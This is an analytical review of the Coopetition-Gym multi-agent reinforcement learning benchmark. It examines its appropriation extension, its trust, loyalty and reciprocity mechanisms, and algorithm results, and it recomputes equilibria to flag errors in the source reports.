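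Pant and Yu compare Coopetition-Gym with five other packages or families of games on four features: continuous choices, adjustable rewards, benchmarks from game theory and games validated against real cases. Only Coopetition-Gym has all four. However, they chose the features, and Melting Pot would do better in a comparison based on visual perception or behaviour in large populations. They describe Coopetition-Gym and Melting Pot as complementary.

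The grid worlds are also better suited to studying appropriation. In Harvest, an agent's own actions determine how much it takes from the shared resource, and researchers can observe that amount. In Coopetition-Gym's basic game, the shares are fixed in advance, and an agent decides only how much to give.

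## Can an agent choose appropriation separately from cooperation?

An agent can choose appropriation separately only if its game has a separate action for it, and none of Coopetition-Gym's twenty games does. In a side experiment, Pant and Yu added one to the S-LCD game, so each agent chose both how much to contribute and how much to appropriate. Under the published payoff, an agent does best by appropriating either everything or nothing, and in most versions of the game it does best by appropriating everything. The trained agents appropriated much less in every case for which Pant and Yu report a figure, probably because the game the agents played had rules that the published payoff leaves out.

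### One scale or two?

Coopetition researchers disagree about whether such a second action makes sense. On the one-scale view, which Pant and Yu call uniaxial, cooperation and competition are opposite ends of a single line, so more of one means less of the other. On the two-scale view, which they call biaxial, a firm can be high or low on each independently. Coopetition-Gym's *Scope and Strategic Roadmap* gives the main argument for each view. The argument for one scale is that firms have limited resources, so they can't use for competing what they have already used for cooperating. The argument for two is that a firm can invest heavily in joint research while competing with its partner on price.

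Pant and Yu's documents cite one early article for both sides of this dispute. In *Competition, cooperation, and the search for economic rents*, Lado, Boyd and Hanlon (1997) asked how firms earn rents, which are profits above what they need to stay in a business. They observed that earlier researchers had mostly treated competition and cooperation as ends of a single continuum, and proposed "distinct but interrelated dimensions" instead. This gave them four kinds of behaviour, including a "syncretic" kind that combines competition with cooperation. Pant and Yu describe the article correctly in their first report, but the roadmap, Coopetition-Gym's *Theoretical Foundations* and Coopetition-Gym's *Environment Reference* all cite it for the one-scale view, although it supports the two-scale view. However, the first report calls the two dimensions "orthogonal", which suggests that neither affects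 the other, while Lado and colleagues call them interrelated.

The Coopetition-Gym paper also classifies Bengtsson and Kock in both ways. A single line can't separate the four relationships Bengtsson and Kock described in 1999. Rivals that merely coexist do very little cooperating or competing, and partners in coopetition do a lot of both, but both pairs would sit in the middle of the line. Bengtsson and Kock's 2000 article, which Pant and Yu cite, concentrates on relationships that mix cooperation and competition, and its classification is more open to debate.

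Luo (2007), in *A coopetition perspective of global competition*, distinguishes four situations between global rivals, whose names fit the four combinations of high and low:

| | Low cooperation | High cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| **High competition** | Contending | Adapting |
| **Low competition** | Isolating | Partnering |

The roadmap lists Luo among authors who use two scales, but it identifies those scales as the intensity and scope of coopetition. The four situations all describe intensity, and Luo treats diversity in a separate typology.

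The best-known example of a relationship high in both cooperation and competition is S-LCD, which Gnyawali and Park studied. Statistical studies of coopetition also tend to treat the two as separate scales. For example, Park and colleagues found that the most innovative semiconductor firms in their study combined high cooperation with fairly high competition, which would be impossible if the two were opposite ends of a single scale.

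The two-scale view therefore has better support as a description of relationships. The argument from limited resources is still sound, but it concerns how much a firm can do, and two separate activities can draw on the same limited resources. Gnyawali and Ryan Charleton complain that the field has treated the simultaneity of competition and cooperation superficially. Defining a game requires more precision, because the modeler must specify which combinations an agent may choose.

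### What an agent can choose

Suppose phone maker A has 100 engineers. In a one-scale game, it chooses only how many to send to the joint plant, and it keeps the rest. Coopetition-Gym's games work this way. The roadmap warns that "defection" in these games means only that an agent keeps its resources, as when A sends nobody. The agent can't undercut its partner's prices or sabotage its partner's products. Competition enters through factors the agent doesn't control during the game, such as bargaining shares, endowments and the weights on partners' payoffs.

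In a two-scale game, A picks two numbers, and the budget determines which pairs are possible. If both activities draw on the same 100 engineers, A could assign 60 to the plant, 30 to features that help its own phone beat B's, and 10 to unrelated work, but it couldn't assign 80 to each activity. If every engineer had to work on one of the two activities, the second number would always be 100 minus the first, so A would have only one choice to make. A firm in Chiambaretto and colleagues' contest model also has only one choice, because it spends on appropriation whatever it does not contribute.

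With separate budgets, A can choose maximum cooperation and maximum appropriation together. Coopetition-Gym plans its two-scale games this way, with two numbers from 0 to 100, one for cooperation and one for competition.

Which version is realistic depends on how a firm appropriates. A shared budget fits when the firm moves engineers from the plant to a private project. Separate budgets fit better when lawyers negotiate transfer prices, because their time doesn't come out of the plant's budget. Neither version fits well when A learns its partner's process, because A's engineers learn it while they work on the joint production line. This learning requires no extra resources, and the more A cooperates, the more its engineers can learn.

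A second choice also makes the game harder to learn and analyse. An agent that tries each action at 21 levels has 21 options in a one-scale game and 441 in a two-scale game with separate budgets.

Biologists have found in similar games that the extra choice can change the results. *The joint evolution of cooperation and competition* (Ito and Doebeli, 2019) models animals or microbes that produce a reward together and then compete over it. Each individual has a level of cooperation and a separate level of competition, and both use up some of its resources. Pairs produce more when they cooperate more, and the individual that competes harder gets a larger share.

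When everyone in the population was alike, competition had no effect on cooperation, since equally strong competitors split the reward evenly. But under some conditions the population divided into types, and the types that cooperated more also competed harder. They therefore kept a disproportionate share of what they helped produce, and average cooperation was higher than without competition. A one-scale model cannot produce this result, because individuals in it can cooperate more only by competing less.

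### The game with two choices

Pant and Yu wanted to know whether their findings depended on giving agents only one choice. They used the S-LCD game for the test because each partner could exploit the shared factory at the other's expense. Agent i chooses a contribution cᵢ, from 0 to its endowment, and an appropriation effort pᵢ, from 0 to 1. Despite its name, the effort costs nothing, so an agent can choose the maximum of both. With two agents, i and j, the payoff is

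Uᵢ = eᵢ − cᵢ + 20 · ln(1 + cᵢ) + αᵢ · G · (1 − β · p̄) + η · pᵢ · G + Dᵢⱼ · πⱼ.

G is the synergy and p̄ is the average of the agents' appropriation efforts. The endowment e, bargaining share α, weight D and partner's payoff π have the same roles as in the one-choice game, and if nobody appropriates, the two games are identical. Two coefficients are new:

- β (beta) is the shared-loss coefficient. It determines how much appropriation shrinks the synergy that the agents split. If β is 0.6 and both appropriate fully, they split only 40 percent of G.
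- η (eta) is the capture coefficient. It determines how much an agent gets by appropriating. If η is 0.4, an agent that appropriates fully receives 40 percent of G in addition to its share of what they split.

Pant and Yu write the synergy term here without its strength of 0.65. The calculations below include it, as the one-choice game does. Leaving it out would make the amounts larger but wouldn't change whether an agent gains from appropriating.

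To see what the coefficients do, suppose that the synergy is 20, the shares are equal and each agent cares only about its own payoff. The table shows what each receives from the synergy:

| β and η | Neither appropriates | Only A appropriates | Both appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 and 0.30 | A 10, B 10 | A 11.5, B 5.5 | A 7, B 7 |
| 0.30 and 0.20 | A 10, B 10 | A 12.5, B 8.5 | A 11, B 11 |

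The first row is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both agents end up with 7 when they could have had 10. In the second row each agent also gains by appropriating, but both do better when both appropriate, because each captures more than it loses from the shared pool.

### What the agents learned

Pant and Yu tried five values of η, from 0.20 to 0.60, and five of β, from 0.30 to 0.90. For each of the 25 combinations, they trained two learning algorithms 30 times each, with a different random seed (the number that starts the random process) every time. They recorded the average appropriation effort during the last tenth of each of the 1,500 training runs.

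Independent soft actor-critic (ISAC) and independent proximal policy optimisation (IPPO) are both algorithms that train each agent separately. ISAC reuses stored experience and rewards an agent for varying its behaviour. IPPO learns only from recent experience and changes the agent's behaviour in small steps.

ISAC's agents appropriated more when η was higher and less when β was higher. At η = 0.20, their average appropriation effort was only about 0.06 even when β was low, compared with about 0.42 at η = 0.40 and the lowest β. Pant and Yu report the overall pattern for values of η up to 0.40, so it's unclear whether the pattern continued at 0.50 and 0.60.

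IPPO's agents ended with zero appropriation in most of the 25 combinations. The exceptions were in a narrow band where both coefficients were low. To test whether the agents had explored too little, Pant and Yu varied the bonus that encourages IPPO to try different actions from half to twenty times its default value, at η = 0.50 and β = 0.30. Most runs still ended at zero, and they concluded that the collapse to zero was a structural feature of how IPPO behaves in this game.

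The test rules out one setting as the cause, but other settings could matter. For example, contributions range from 0 to 100 and appropriation from 0 to 1, so a random change that barely affects contributions could move appropriation across its whole range. Rescaling the actions would be an easy way to check whether this matters.

At η = 0.40, ISAC's agents appropriated somewhat more when β was 0.90 than when it was 0.75, although a higher β should discourage appropriation. Pant and Yu suspected that the runs fell into two clusters, one with appropriation near zero and one with high appropriation. They checked with Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a set of results is from the nearest distribution with a single peak. They found no sign of two clusters in this combination (p = 0.88) or in six others, and withdrew the idea.

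They instead describe the results as a single cluster with a wide spread. That reading is reasonable, although a test on 30 runs could miss a small second cluster. They also don't report testing whether the increase was larger than chance would produce.

Pant and Yu did 60 more runs to check whether the results held for other algorithms. They trained MADDPG and MASAC, which both use information about all the agents during training, 30 times each with η = 0.40 and β = 0.60. MADDPG's appropriation was within two standard deviations of ISAC's. They report that MASAC's rewards grew out of control, as in some other games, but they don't report how much its agents appropriated.

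Pant and Yu conclude that the findings generalise across families of algorithms. The evidence is that one algorithm roughly agreed with ISAC at one of 25 combinations. IPPO behaved quite differently. The experiments leave the original question mostly open because they report how much agents appropriated, but not whether the main findings from the one-choice games still held.

### The best reply is all or nothing

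The printed payoff makes it possible to calculate what the agents should have done, at least in a single round. Suppose agent i raises its appropriation from 0 to 1. It captures η · G. The average effort rises by 1/N, where N is the number of agents, so the synergy they split shrinks by (β/N) · G. Agent i bears its own share αᵢ of that loss, and it also counts part of its partners' losses through the weights D. It therefore gains if

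η > (β/N) · (αᵢ + sum of Dᵢⱼ · αⱼ over its partners).

Neither side of this condition depends on how much anyone appropriates, so each additional unit of appropriation has the same value to the agent. The agent's best reply is therefore to appropriate everything (1) when the condition holds and nothing (0) when η is below the cut-off. At exact equality, all amounts are equally good for the agent.

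With the bargaining shares (0.55 for Samsung and 0.45 for Sony) and weights (0.64 and 0.86) from the one-choice game, the cut-off for η is 0.42 times β for Samsung and 0.46 times β for Sony. The table shows who should appropriate fully:

| | β = 0.30 | β = 0.45 | β = 0.60 | β = 0.75 | β = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **η = 0.20** | Both | Samsung | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| **η = 0.30** | Both | Both | Both | Neither | Neither |
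| **η = 0.40** | Both | Both | Both | Both | Samsung |
| **η = 0.50** | Both | Both | Both | Both | Both |
| **η = 0.60** | Both | Both | Both | Both | Both |

Both firms should appropriate fully in 18 of the 25 combinations. ISAC's agents correctly appropriate more as η rises and less as β rises, but the amounts are far from the best replies. At the lowest β, the best reply is 1 whether η is 0.20 or 0.40, but ISAC's agents chose about 0.06 and 0.42 respectively. IPPO's agents chose zero, which is also wrong in most of the combinations, including the one where Pant and Yu tested IPPO's exploration.

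These mismatches don't depend on the exact weights. Because the shares add up to 1 and no weight is above 1, the cut-off is at most β/2. At β = 0.30 that limit is 0.15, which is below every η in the experiment. If the partner's payoff in the formula left out the effects of appropriation, the cut-off would be even lower.

The calculation may help explain the odd result at η = 0.40 and β = 0.90. Samsung's cut-off there is 0.38 and Sony's is 0.42, so η is almost exactly halfway between them. With the contributions from the one-choice equilibrium, Samsung would gain about 0.4 per round by appropriating fully and Sony would lose about 0.3, out of total rewards of more than 200 each. With differences this small, chance could easily determine where a run ends up, which fits the wide spread that Pant and Yu found. The calculation doesn't explain why the average was higher than at β = 0.75.

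### Appropriation that enlarges the pie

In this game, appropriation often adds value, although it should only change who gets it. If the bargaining shares add up to 1, an agent that appropriates fully captures η · G for itself and reduces the synergy that everyone splits by (β/N) · G, so the partners' total payoff rises when η is greater than β/N. With two agents, the total rises in 17 of the 25 combinations, stays the same in one, and falls in seven.

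The experiment therefore contains very little of the conflict it was meant to study, in which an agent gains from an action that makes the partners worse off as a group. By the calculation above, this conflict occurs only in the two combinations where Samsung appropriates and Sony doesn't. The weights are partly responsible, because agents trained only on their private payoffs would face the conflict in six combinations.

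In this game appropriation can even encourage contributions, because each agent captures a fraction of G, which grows with what the agents contribute. At η = 0.40 and β = 0.60, with the same bargaining shares, full appropriation by both firms raises equilibrium contributions from 26.6 to about 29 for Samsung and from 27.4 to about 30 for Sony. The sum of the private payoffs also rises, from 296.8 to about 301.

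In the contest model, partners had to contribute less in order to appropriate more. In Pant and Yu's game, an agent gives up nothing to appropriate, and what it captures reduces the others' shares only through β. The game is closer to Khanna, Gulati and Nohria's account of private benefits, because those come on top of what the venture itself earns. It may therefore be a fair model of learning from a partner, but it is a poor model of fighting over a fixed sum.

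### Why did the agents appropriate so little?

Part of the gap between the best replies and the learned behaviour could come from weak incentives. At η = 0.20 and β = 0.30, full appropriation would raise Sony's reward by only about 1.1 per round, from about 276. An algorithm could easily miss a difference of 0.4 percent amid the random variation of training. But an agent that can't tell whether appropriation raises its reward should choose fairly random amounts, especially under ISAC, which rewards varied behaviour. An average of 0.42 is consistent with that, whereas an average of 0.06 suggests that something in the game made appropriation lower the agent's reward.

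Lost trust may have been that cost. According to Coopetition-Gym's *SLCD-v0*, the one-choice S-LCD game tracks trust between the firms by default and ends early if average trust drops below 0.05. The documentation covers only contributions, so it doesn't show whether appropriation affects trust. If it does, agents would have a strong reason to appropriate less. In a 40-round game, full appropriation at η = 0.20 and β = 0.30 would earn Sony about 43 in total, while ending the game one round early would reduce its total by about 276.

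Another candidate is the way capture depends on effort. When Pant and Yu later fitted the two-choice game to the venture's history, they adjusted a "trust restoration rate" (κ) and an "appropriation-capture exponent" (ξ). Neither appears in the printed payoff, and the package's documentation doesn't help to place them in the formula because it uses κ and ξ for other quantities.

If the exponent applies to p, an agent captures η · p^ξ · G. An exponent of 5, the value Pant and Yu got from fitting, would make small amounts of appropriation nearly worthless. At η = 0.40 and β = 0.30, Samsung would lose by appropriating any amount below about 0.75, although full appropriation would still be its best reply. An agent that started below about 0.5 and adjusted in small steps would drift down to zero. This could explain IPPO's collapse, but Pant and Yu don't give the exponent for the 1,500 runs. For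 partial appropriation to be the best reply at the same η and β, the exponent would have to be below about a third. But no single exponent produces both 0.06 and 0.42 at the lowest β.

In Ito and Doebeli's model, competition can also settle at an intermediate level if each additional unit of competition costs more than the last. For example, suppose two equal individuals compete for a reward of 20, and one more unit of competition would win either of them 5. If competing at level y costs y², one more unit costs about 2y, so each stops at a level of 2.5. If each additional unit instead costs less than the last, competition either disappears or keeps growing, depending on its starting level.

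Adding a cost of this kind to Pant and Yu's payoff would also allow intermediate amounts of appropriation, but it wouldn't easily reproduce their numbers. If the cost were a multiple of p², appropriation would be proportional to its net benefit. At the lowest β, with contributions held fixed, that benefit is about four times as large at η = 0.40 as at η = 0.20, while the reported effort is seven times as large.

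### Planned games with active competition

Pant and Yu describe the two-choice game as a preliminary extension. They plan a second version of Coopetition-Gym with full two-scale games, alongside the existing twenty, and four more technical reports. Coopetition-Gym outlines the reports as follows:

| Report | Subject | What it would add |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth | Value capture and market competition | A separate choice of how hard to compete, for example on price |
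| Sixth | Sabotage and defence | A third choice, which harms a rival's output at a cost to the saboteur |
| Seventh | Firms that meet in several markets | Retaliation in one market for conduct in another |
| Eighth | Rival coalitions | Cooperation within groups that compete with each other |

The fifth report would address the main weakness of the (c, p) game. In its sketched reward, cooperation determines the total value, competition determines each agent's share, and an agent also pays for competing:

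reward = share × total value − cost of competing.

Competing harder now moves value from one agent to another and uses up resources, as in the contest models, but it can no longer enlarge the total. The roadmap does not specify the share and cost functions, and the results will depend on them. If shares are proportional to effort and each unit of effort uses up one unit of value, two equal agents will waste half of the total value. With the functions that Ito and Doebeli used, the agents might compete moderately or not at all.

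Pant and Yu also plan a paper that compares three versions of the game: the original with one choice, the extension with c and p, and a full two-scale version. Agents may earn different amounts across versions because they behave differently or only because the payoff rules differ. For example, at η = 0.40 and β = 0.60, two agents that contributed the same amounts in the first two versions would earn more in the second if both appropriated fully, because a synergy of 20 would then produce payments of 24.

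## How do trust, loyalty and reciprocity change the game over time?

In the basic game, an agent's payoff depends only on what the agents contribute in the current round. Pant and Yu add three mechanisms that make past conduct matter: trust between partners, loyalty within teams, and reciprocity toward a partner whose behaviour changes. The mechanisms differ greatly in strength. With the default numbers, repairing trust after one betrayal takes 13 rounds of full cooperation, or longer if the game tracks reputation. A little loyalty is enough to make a team of four contribute everything it can, while reciprocity barely changes an agent's reward. An agent trained on its private reward receives none of the terms these mechanisms add.

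### Trust

Pant and Yu (2025), in *Trust Dynamics in Strategic Coopetition*, represent one firm's trust in another as a number, T, between 0 and 1. In each round, the firm compares its partner's contribution, a, with a baseline, b, which is the contribution it expected. The baseline might come from a contract, an industry norm or the partner's past behaviour. The difference produces a signal:

s = tanh(a − b).

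The function tanh (the hyperbolic tangent) turns any number into one between −1 and 1. Trust then changes as follows:

- If s is positive, T rises by 0.10 · s · (1 − T).
- If s is negative, T falls by 0.30 · |s| · T.

A full-strength positive signal therefore closes 10 percent of the gap to full trust, while a full-strength negative signal removes 30 percent of current trust. If trust is 0.90, one full-strength betrayal lowers it to 0.63, and it takes 13 fully cooperative rounds to bring it back to at least 0.90.

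Pant and Yu describe trust as falling three times as fast as it builds. That is true of the two rates, but the actual changes also depend on the current level of trust:

| Current trust | Gain from full cooperation | Loss from full betrayal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| 0.25 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.27 |

A betrayal between close partners lowers trust 27 times as much as a cooperative round raises it, while a betrayal between partners who hardly trust each other lowers trust less than a cooperative round raises it. In the long run, trust in a partner that betrays at random in one round out of ten averages about 0.75, and trust in one that betrays in half of all rounds averages 0.25.

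Psychological research, including work by Paul Slovic and by Paul Rozin and Edward Royzman, supports the idea that bad events affect trust more than good ones. The evidence for the exact ratio is weaker. Pant and Yu report that a median ratio of 3 emerged across 78,125 combinations of parameters, but this ratio is just the rate at which trust erodes divided by the rate at which it builds, and both rates are inputs to their model. They tried five erosion rates centred on 0.30 and five building rates centred on 0.10, so the median follows from the values they chose and isn't evidence about how trust behaves.

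Even a small shortfall also produces a signal of nearly full strength. The signal is −0.96 when a partner contributes 2 units less than expected, and −1 when it contributes 50 less. In games where contributions run from 0 to 100, a trivial shortfall therefore damages trust almost as much as a complete withdrawal. Splitting a shortfall over two rounds damages trust more. Starting from 0.90, trust falls to 0.64 after one shortfall of 2 units and to 0.54 after two shortfalls of 1 unit.

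Trust affects rewards through an extra term in the agent's utility:

0.20 · T · (aⱼ − bⱼ) · aᵢ.

Here aᵢ is the agent's own contribution, and aⱼ − bⱼ is how much more its partner contributes than expected. The term raises the agent's payoff from contributing when a trusted partner gives more than expected. When contributions range from 0 to 100, this term can outweigh the rest of the payoff. If trust is 0.90 and the partner contributes 6 more than expected, each unit the agent contributes adds 1.08 to its payoff through this term alone, more than the agent gives up by contributing it, so its best reply in that round is to contribute its whole endowment.

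If trust is zero, the term disappears and the agent returns to the basic game, where Samsung and Sony would each contribute about 27. So distrust removes a reason to be generous, but it doesn't make an agent protect itself. The model therefore leaves out much of what management researchers mean by distrust, such as a firm restricting its partner's access to technical documents.

The model does represent their finding that partners build trust through repeated dealings and can lose it suddenly. But its agents observe each other's contributions exactly, whereas trust matters most when conduct is hard to observe. A real firm may not know, for example, whether its partner has kept its best engineers off the joint project. Pant and Yu also define trust as belief in a partner's reliability, competence and benevolence, but combine all three into one number, so a partner that fails to deliver because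 its factory floods loses as much trust as one that cheats.

### Reputation

The trust report also tracks reputation damage, R, a slower-changing measure of past violations that runs from 0 (a clean record) to 1. A full-strength betrayal closes 60 percent of the gap between R and 1, and 3 percent of existing damage fades each round. Damage slows the recovery of trust because the rule multiplies every gain in trust by 1 − R.

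In the earlier example, the betrayal that lowers trust from 0.90 to 0.63 also raises R from 0 to 0.60. The first cooperative round then closes only 4 percent of the gap rather than 10 percent. The gains in trust grow as the damage fades, and trust returns to 0.90 after 23 rounds.

Dependence makes the initial fall in trust larger. The full rule multiplies each loss by 1 + 0.5 · D, where D is the firm's dependence on its partner. With a D of 0.86, Sony's trust in Samsung would fall from 0.90 to 0.51. This effect is more realistic than the one D has in the basic payoff, where dependence makes a firm more content when its partner gains at its expense. The games with trust include both effects.

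*Trust Dynamics*, a page of Coopetition-Gym's documentation, gives a different rule, in which 1 − R is a ceiling on trust. After the betrayal in the example, the ceiling is 0.40 but trust is still 0.63. The formula moves trust toward the ceiling even when the partner cooperates, so nine rounds of full cooperation would lower trust to 0.54. Trust would return to 0.90 only after about 71 rounds, which is longer than some of the games last.

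Under the documentation's equations, trust recovers slowly after a violation, because the damage halves every 23 rounds and the ceiling on trust rises as the damage fades. This contradicts the documentation's statement that even endless cooperation can't restore trust. In the page's example, trust starts at 0.30 after a violation and supposedly never rises above 0.60, but by the printed formulas it would reach about 0.87 after 50 cooperative rounds. In the trust report's simulations, trust after 35 rounds of cooperation was higher than before the violation in at least three-quarters of the settings.

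Trust can take years to recover after severe violations. Pant and Yu simulate the Renault–Nissan alliance, using four quarters of serious violations to represent the crisis after its leader, Carlos Ghosn, was arrested in 2018. In the simulation, trust falls from 1.0 to 0.15 and recovers to only 0.45 after about six years of renewed cooperation.

Because losses are larger than gains at most levels of trust, a steady partner can earn much more trust than an erratic one. The documentation compares a program that always contributes the same amount with one that contributes at random. On average, the steady program contributed 55 percent of its endowment and the random one 48 percent, but their final trust levels were 99 percent and 7 percent. The steady program also earned nearly three times as much. The documentation attributes the difference to consistency, which is plausible, but the steady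 program also contributed more. The steady program's success also depends on the baseline, since a program that always contributed slightly less than expected would lose trust in every round.

### Loyalty and the free-rider problem

The loyalty mechanism applies to teams whose members produce something together and share it equally. In the Coopetition-Gym paper, Pant and Yu set the team's output at

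Q = 25 · A^0.7,

where A is the sum of the members' contributions. Each of n members receives Q/n and pays 1 for every unit it contributes, up to a maximum of 50. A member therefore bears the full cost of its own effort but receives only a fraction of what that effort produces. Economists call this the free-rider problem, and Bengt Holmström analysed it formally in 1982.

A selfish member of a four-agent team keeps contributing until one more unit raises its quarter of the output by exactly 1:

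(25 · 0.7 / 4) · A^(−0.3) = 1.

Solving for A gives a team total of 4.375^(1/0.3), or about 137, so each member contributes 34.2 in the symmetric equilibrium. The Coopetition-Gym paper instead reports 3.53 per member. At that level, one more unit from any member would raise that member's share of the output by almost 2 and cost it only 1, so every member would want to contribute more.

| Each member contributes | Team output | Each member earns |
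|---|---|---|
| 3.53 (printed equilibrium) | 160 | 36 |
| 34.2 (solution of the stated payoff) | 783 | 161 |
| 50 (maximum) | 1,020 | 205 |

Part of the discrepancy comes from the source report on loyalty, where Pant and Yu give the formula for the team's total but label it as each member's contribution. A later equation in the same report correctly uses it as the total, subtracting what the other members contribute to find one member's best reply. The mislabelled formula isn't the source of the 3.53, though, because it gives 137 for these values. The natural logarithm of 34.2 is 3.53, so someone may have left out the final step of the calculation, but that is a guess.

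The source report's worked example has a similar error. It describes six software developers who can each contribute up to 10, and gives a selfish contribution of 3.5^3.33 ≈ 0.62. But 3.5^3.33 is about 65, which is again the team's total. Each developer would want to contribute a sixth of that, or 10.8, which is more than the maximum, so even a completely selfish team would work at full capacity. The simulations may not share these errors. Pant and Yu report that simulated contributions were within 5 percent of the analytical prediction in 96.5 percent of settings, which suggests that their code divides the total by the number of members.

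The correction makes the four-agent dilemma much milder. Selfish members contribute 68 percent of the maximum and earn 79 percent of what they could earn together. If researchers compared a learning algorithm that found this equilibrium with the printed figure, it would look almost ten times as cooperative as a selfish agent. The dilemma is more serious in larger teams. With six members and the same payoff, the total falls to 35, or about 6 each.

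Only the total matters to a selfish member, so contributions can also be very unequal. If three members contribute 45.7 each and the fourth contributes nothing, the total is still 137 and nobody can gain by changing their own contribution. The free rider earns 196 and the others earn 150. In the basic game, by contrast, one partner that contributes nothing eliminates the synergy for everyone.

### How loyalty works

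Each member has a loyalty score, θ (theta), which is its average contribution over recent rounds divided by the maximum. A member that has averaged 25 out of 50 has a loyalty of 0.5. The integrated reward then includes a bonus:

θ · (0.8 · teammates' average payoff + 0.3 · own cost).

A loyal member thus counts part of its teammates' success as its own and finds its own effort less burdensome. If all four members contribute 34.2, each has a loyalty of 0.68, and the loyalty bonus adds about 95 to a payoff of 161. A member that never contributes has zero loyalty and gets no bonus.

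In a team of four, a loyalty score of only about 0.11 changes the equilibrium so that every member wants to contribute the maximum. A member reaches that score by averaging 5.3 per round. Selfish members already contribute far more than this, so the loyalty bonus should quickly remove the dilemma. A team of six needs a score of about 0.66, but it can still reach this if members start by contributing 6 each, because higher contributions raise loyalty, which raises contributions again.

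This resembles the virtuous cycle that management researchers describe, and the source report also shows a vicious cycle. In that report, Pant and Yu let loyalty rise when a team exceeded its output target and fall when it didn't. Loyalty rose from 0.30 to 0.78 on average in teams that met their targets and fell to 0.14 in teams that missed them.

The source report scores loyalty from a person's time in the team, social ties, importance to the team and stated commitment. The software uses only past contributions, so it can't distinguish a devoted member from one who works hard for a bonus. Measuring loyalty this way also makes the explanation somewhat circular, because loyalty is supposed to explain why members contribute more. The report's bonus is also stronger, because it uses the teammates' combined payoff instead of their average. In a team of four, this triples the weight on how a member's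 effort affects the others.

The mechanism draws on research showing that people who identify with a group work harder for it. It may help explain projects such as the Apache web server, where 15 people wrote more than 80 percent of the code changes. But some of those people may have contributed more because they were more skilled, enjoyed the work or wanted a reputation that would help their careers. The model divides the output equally, so members never compete for a larger share, which makes it more a model of cooperation within a team than of coopetition.

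### Reciprocity

In the reciprocity games, an agent reacts when its partner's behaviour changes. The signal is the partner's current contribution minus the partner's average contribution over the previous five rounds. The five-round window represents limited memory, whereas players in classical models of repeated games remember every earlier round.

Pant and Yu illustrate the idea with an app platform. When the platform changes its software, it may give developers good documentation and plenty of time to adapt, or little of either. Depending on how the platform has treated them recently, developers invest in their apps or delay updates, and the platform then adjusts its policy.

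The formula adds this amount to an agent's utility for each partner:

T · (1 + 0.6 · D) · D · tanh(signal).

Trust and dependence both strengthen the reaction. With trust at 0.90 and dependence (D) at 0.86, the largest possible reward or punishment is about 1.2. In a game with S-LCD's payoffs, Sony's integrated reward is about 276, so a learning algorithm could easily miss a change of that size.

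The formula also leaves out the agent's own contribution, so an agent gets a small bonus when its partner becomes more generous, whether or not it does anything in return. It therefore has no immediate reason to reciprocate, though it might learn to contribute in ways that influence its partner's later behavior. The corresponding term in the trust report includes the agent's own contribution, which is why that term has a much larger effect.

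Comparing a partner only with its own past has odd results. Suppose a partner has always contributed 40, then drops to 20 and stays there. The average adjusts from 40 to 36, 32, 28, 24 and 20, so the signal shrinks from −20 to 0. Because tanh keeps even a signal of −4 near full strength, the agent's utility falls for five rounds and then returns to normal, although the partner still contributes half of what it once did. If the partner later goes back to 40, the signal is positive for five rounds.

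A partner that has always contributed nothing produces no negative signal, just as one that has always contributed everything produces no positive signal. If the first partner raises its contribution from 0 to 2, the agent reacts nearly as it would to a partner that goes from 50 to 100. The trust layer could detect a permanent defector if it measured contributions against a fixed standard, such as a contract. But trust would then fall toward zero, and because the formula multiplies the reaction by trust, the agent would react even less.

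Pant and Yu describe the mechanism as graduated sanctions, which grow as a partner continues to defect. The idea comes from Elinor Ostrom, who found that communities that successfully manage shared resources often punish a first offence lightly and repeated offences more heavily. In the printed formula, however, the punishment is strongest at the start and disappears once the agent gets used to the defection, unless the partner keeps reducing its contribution.

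The formula better represents how a firm reacts to a sudden change, such as a partner moving two engineers from a joint plant to a private project. But the agents can communicate only through their contributions, so a partner that cuts its contribution can't explain why, whereas firms in a virtuous cycle explain such cuts.

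## What do learning algorithms do in these games?

In Pant and Yu's main study, the strongest all-round algorithm was ISAC, which trains each agent separately. In the collective-action games, it earned about as much as the best constant contribution would. Several other algorithms did worse than a program that contributes at random. The ranking depended partly on the reward, but some of the largest differences probably came from software settings or failed calculations and had little to do with cooperation.

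### The study

Pant and Yu trained 16 algorithms on the twenty games under the private, integrated and cooperative rewards, with seven random seeds for each combination. That makes 6,720 training runs, or slightly fewer, because one algorithm doesn't work with only two agents. They later added at least three more seeds for many combinations.

Most of the study's 25,708 published result files appear to come from programs that don't learn. These include 101 programs that each always contribute a fixed percentage of their endowment, from 0 to 100. With seven seeds and twenty games, those 101 programs would account for 14,140 of the 16,835 files for the integrated reward.

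Each algorithm kept its standard settings in every game. Its score is its return, the total reward over an episode (one complete play of a game). Because one algorithm trained all the agents in a run, a high return means that agents trained the same way do well together, but they might not do well against agents trained by another algorithm.

### Independent training or a shared critic

Many learning algorithms combine a policy, which chooses actions, with a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow. Seven of the 16 algorithms train each agent independently, using only that agent's observations and rewards. Independent training is difficult because the other agents are learning too, so an action that worked earlier may stop working.

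The other nine pool information during training, typically through a shared critic that receives every agent's observations. The critic can help distinguish a low reward caused by an agent's own action from one caused by its partner's. After training, each agent acts on its own observations. Rival firms might not accept this kind of training, since one program would need access to both firms' information.

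The table compares the best algorithm of each kind under the integrated reward:

| Games | Best independent | Best with shared training | Independent algorithm's lead | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interdependence | ISAC | QMIX | −4.8% | −6.7% to −2.8% |
| Trust | ISAC | COMA | +7.7% | +2.8% to +13.1% |
| Collective action | ISAC | MASAC | +11.8% | +6.6% to +19.4% |
| Reciprocity | ISAC | COMA | −2.9% | −6.8% to +1.5% |

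The last interval includes zero, so the study doesn't establish which kind is better in the reciprocity games. In one passage, Pant and Yu contradict these results, writing that shared training did better in the collective-action games and that independent training did as well or better in the reciprocity games. Their tables and charts agree on what did best, so they are more reliable than that passage.

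ISAC's lead in the collective-action games depends heavily on the Apache web server game, which accounts for 87 percent of ISAC's total return across the five games in that group. The confidence interval reflects variation between training runs, so it doesn't show how the result would change with a different set of games. MASAC's average is also higher in a second table, which would reduce ISAC's lead to 6.6 percent.

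Pant and Yu suggest that a shared critic performs poorly when the agents' actions keep changing trust or loyalty, because its estimates become outdated. That is plausible, but trust also affects rewards in the reciprocity games, where shared training did at least as well.

The choice of algorithm mattered much more than whether training was shared. ISAC and IPPO both train agents independently, but in the interdependence games ISAC had an average return of 65,364, while IPPO averaged 13,489, less than the 17,595 of a program that contributes at random. ISAC's return was almost five times IPPO's, but only about 5 percent below that of the best algorithm with shared training.

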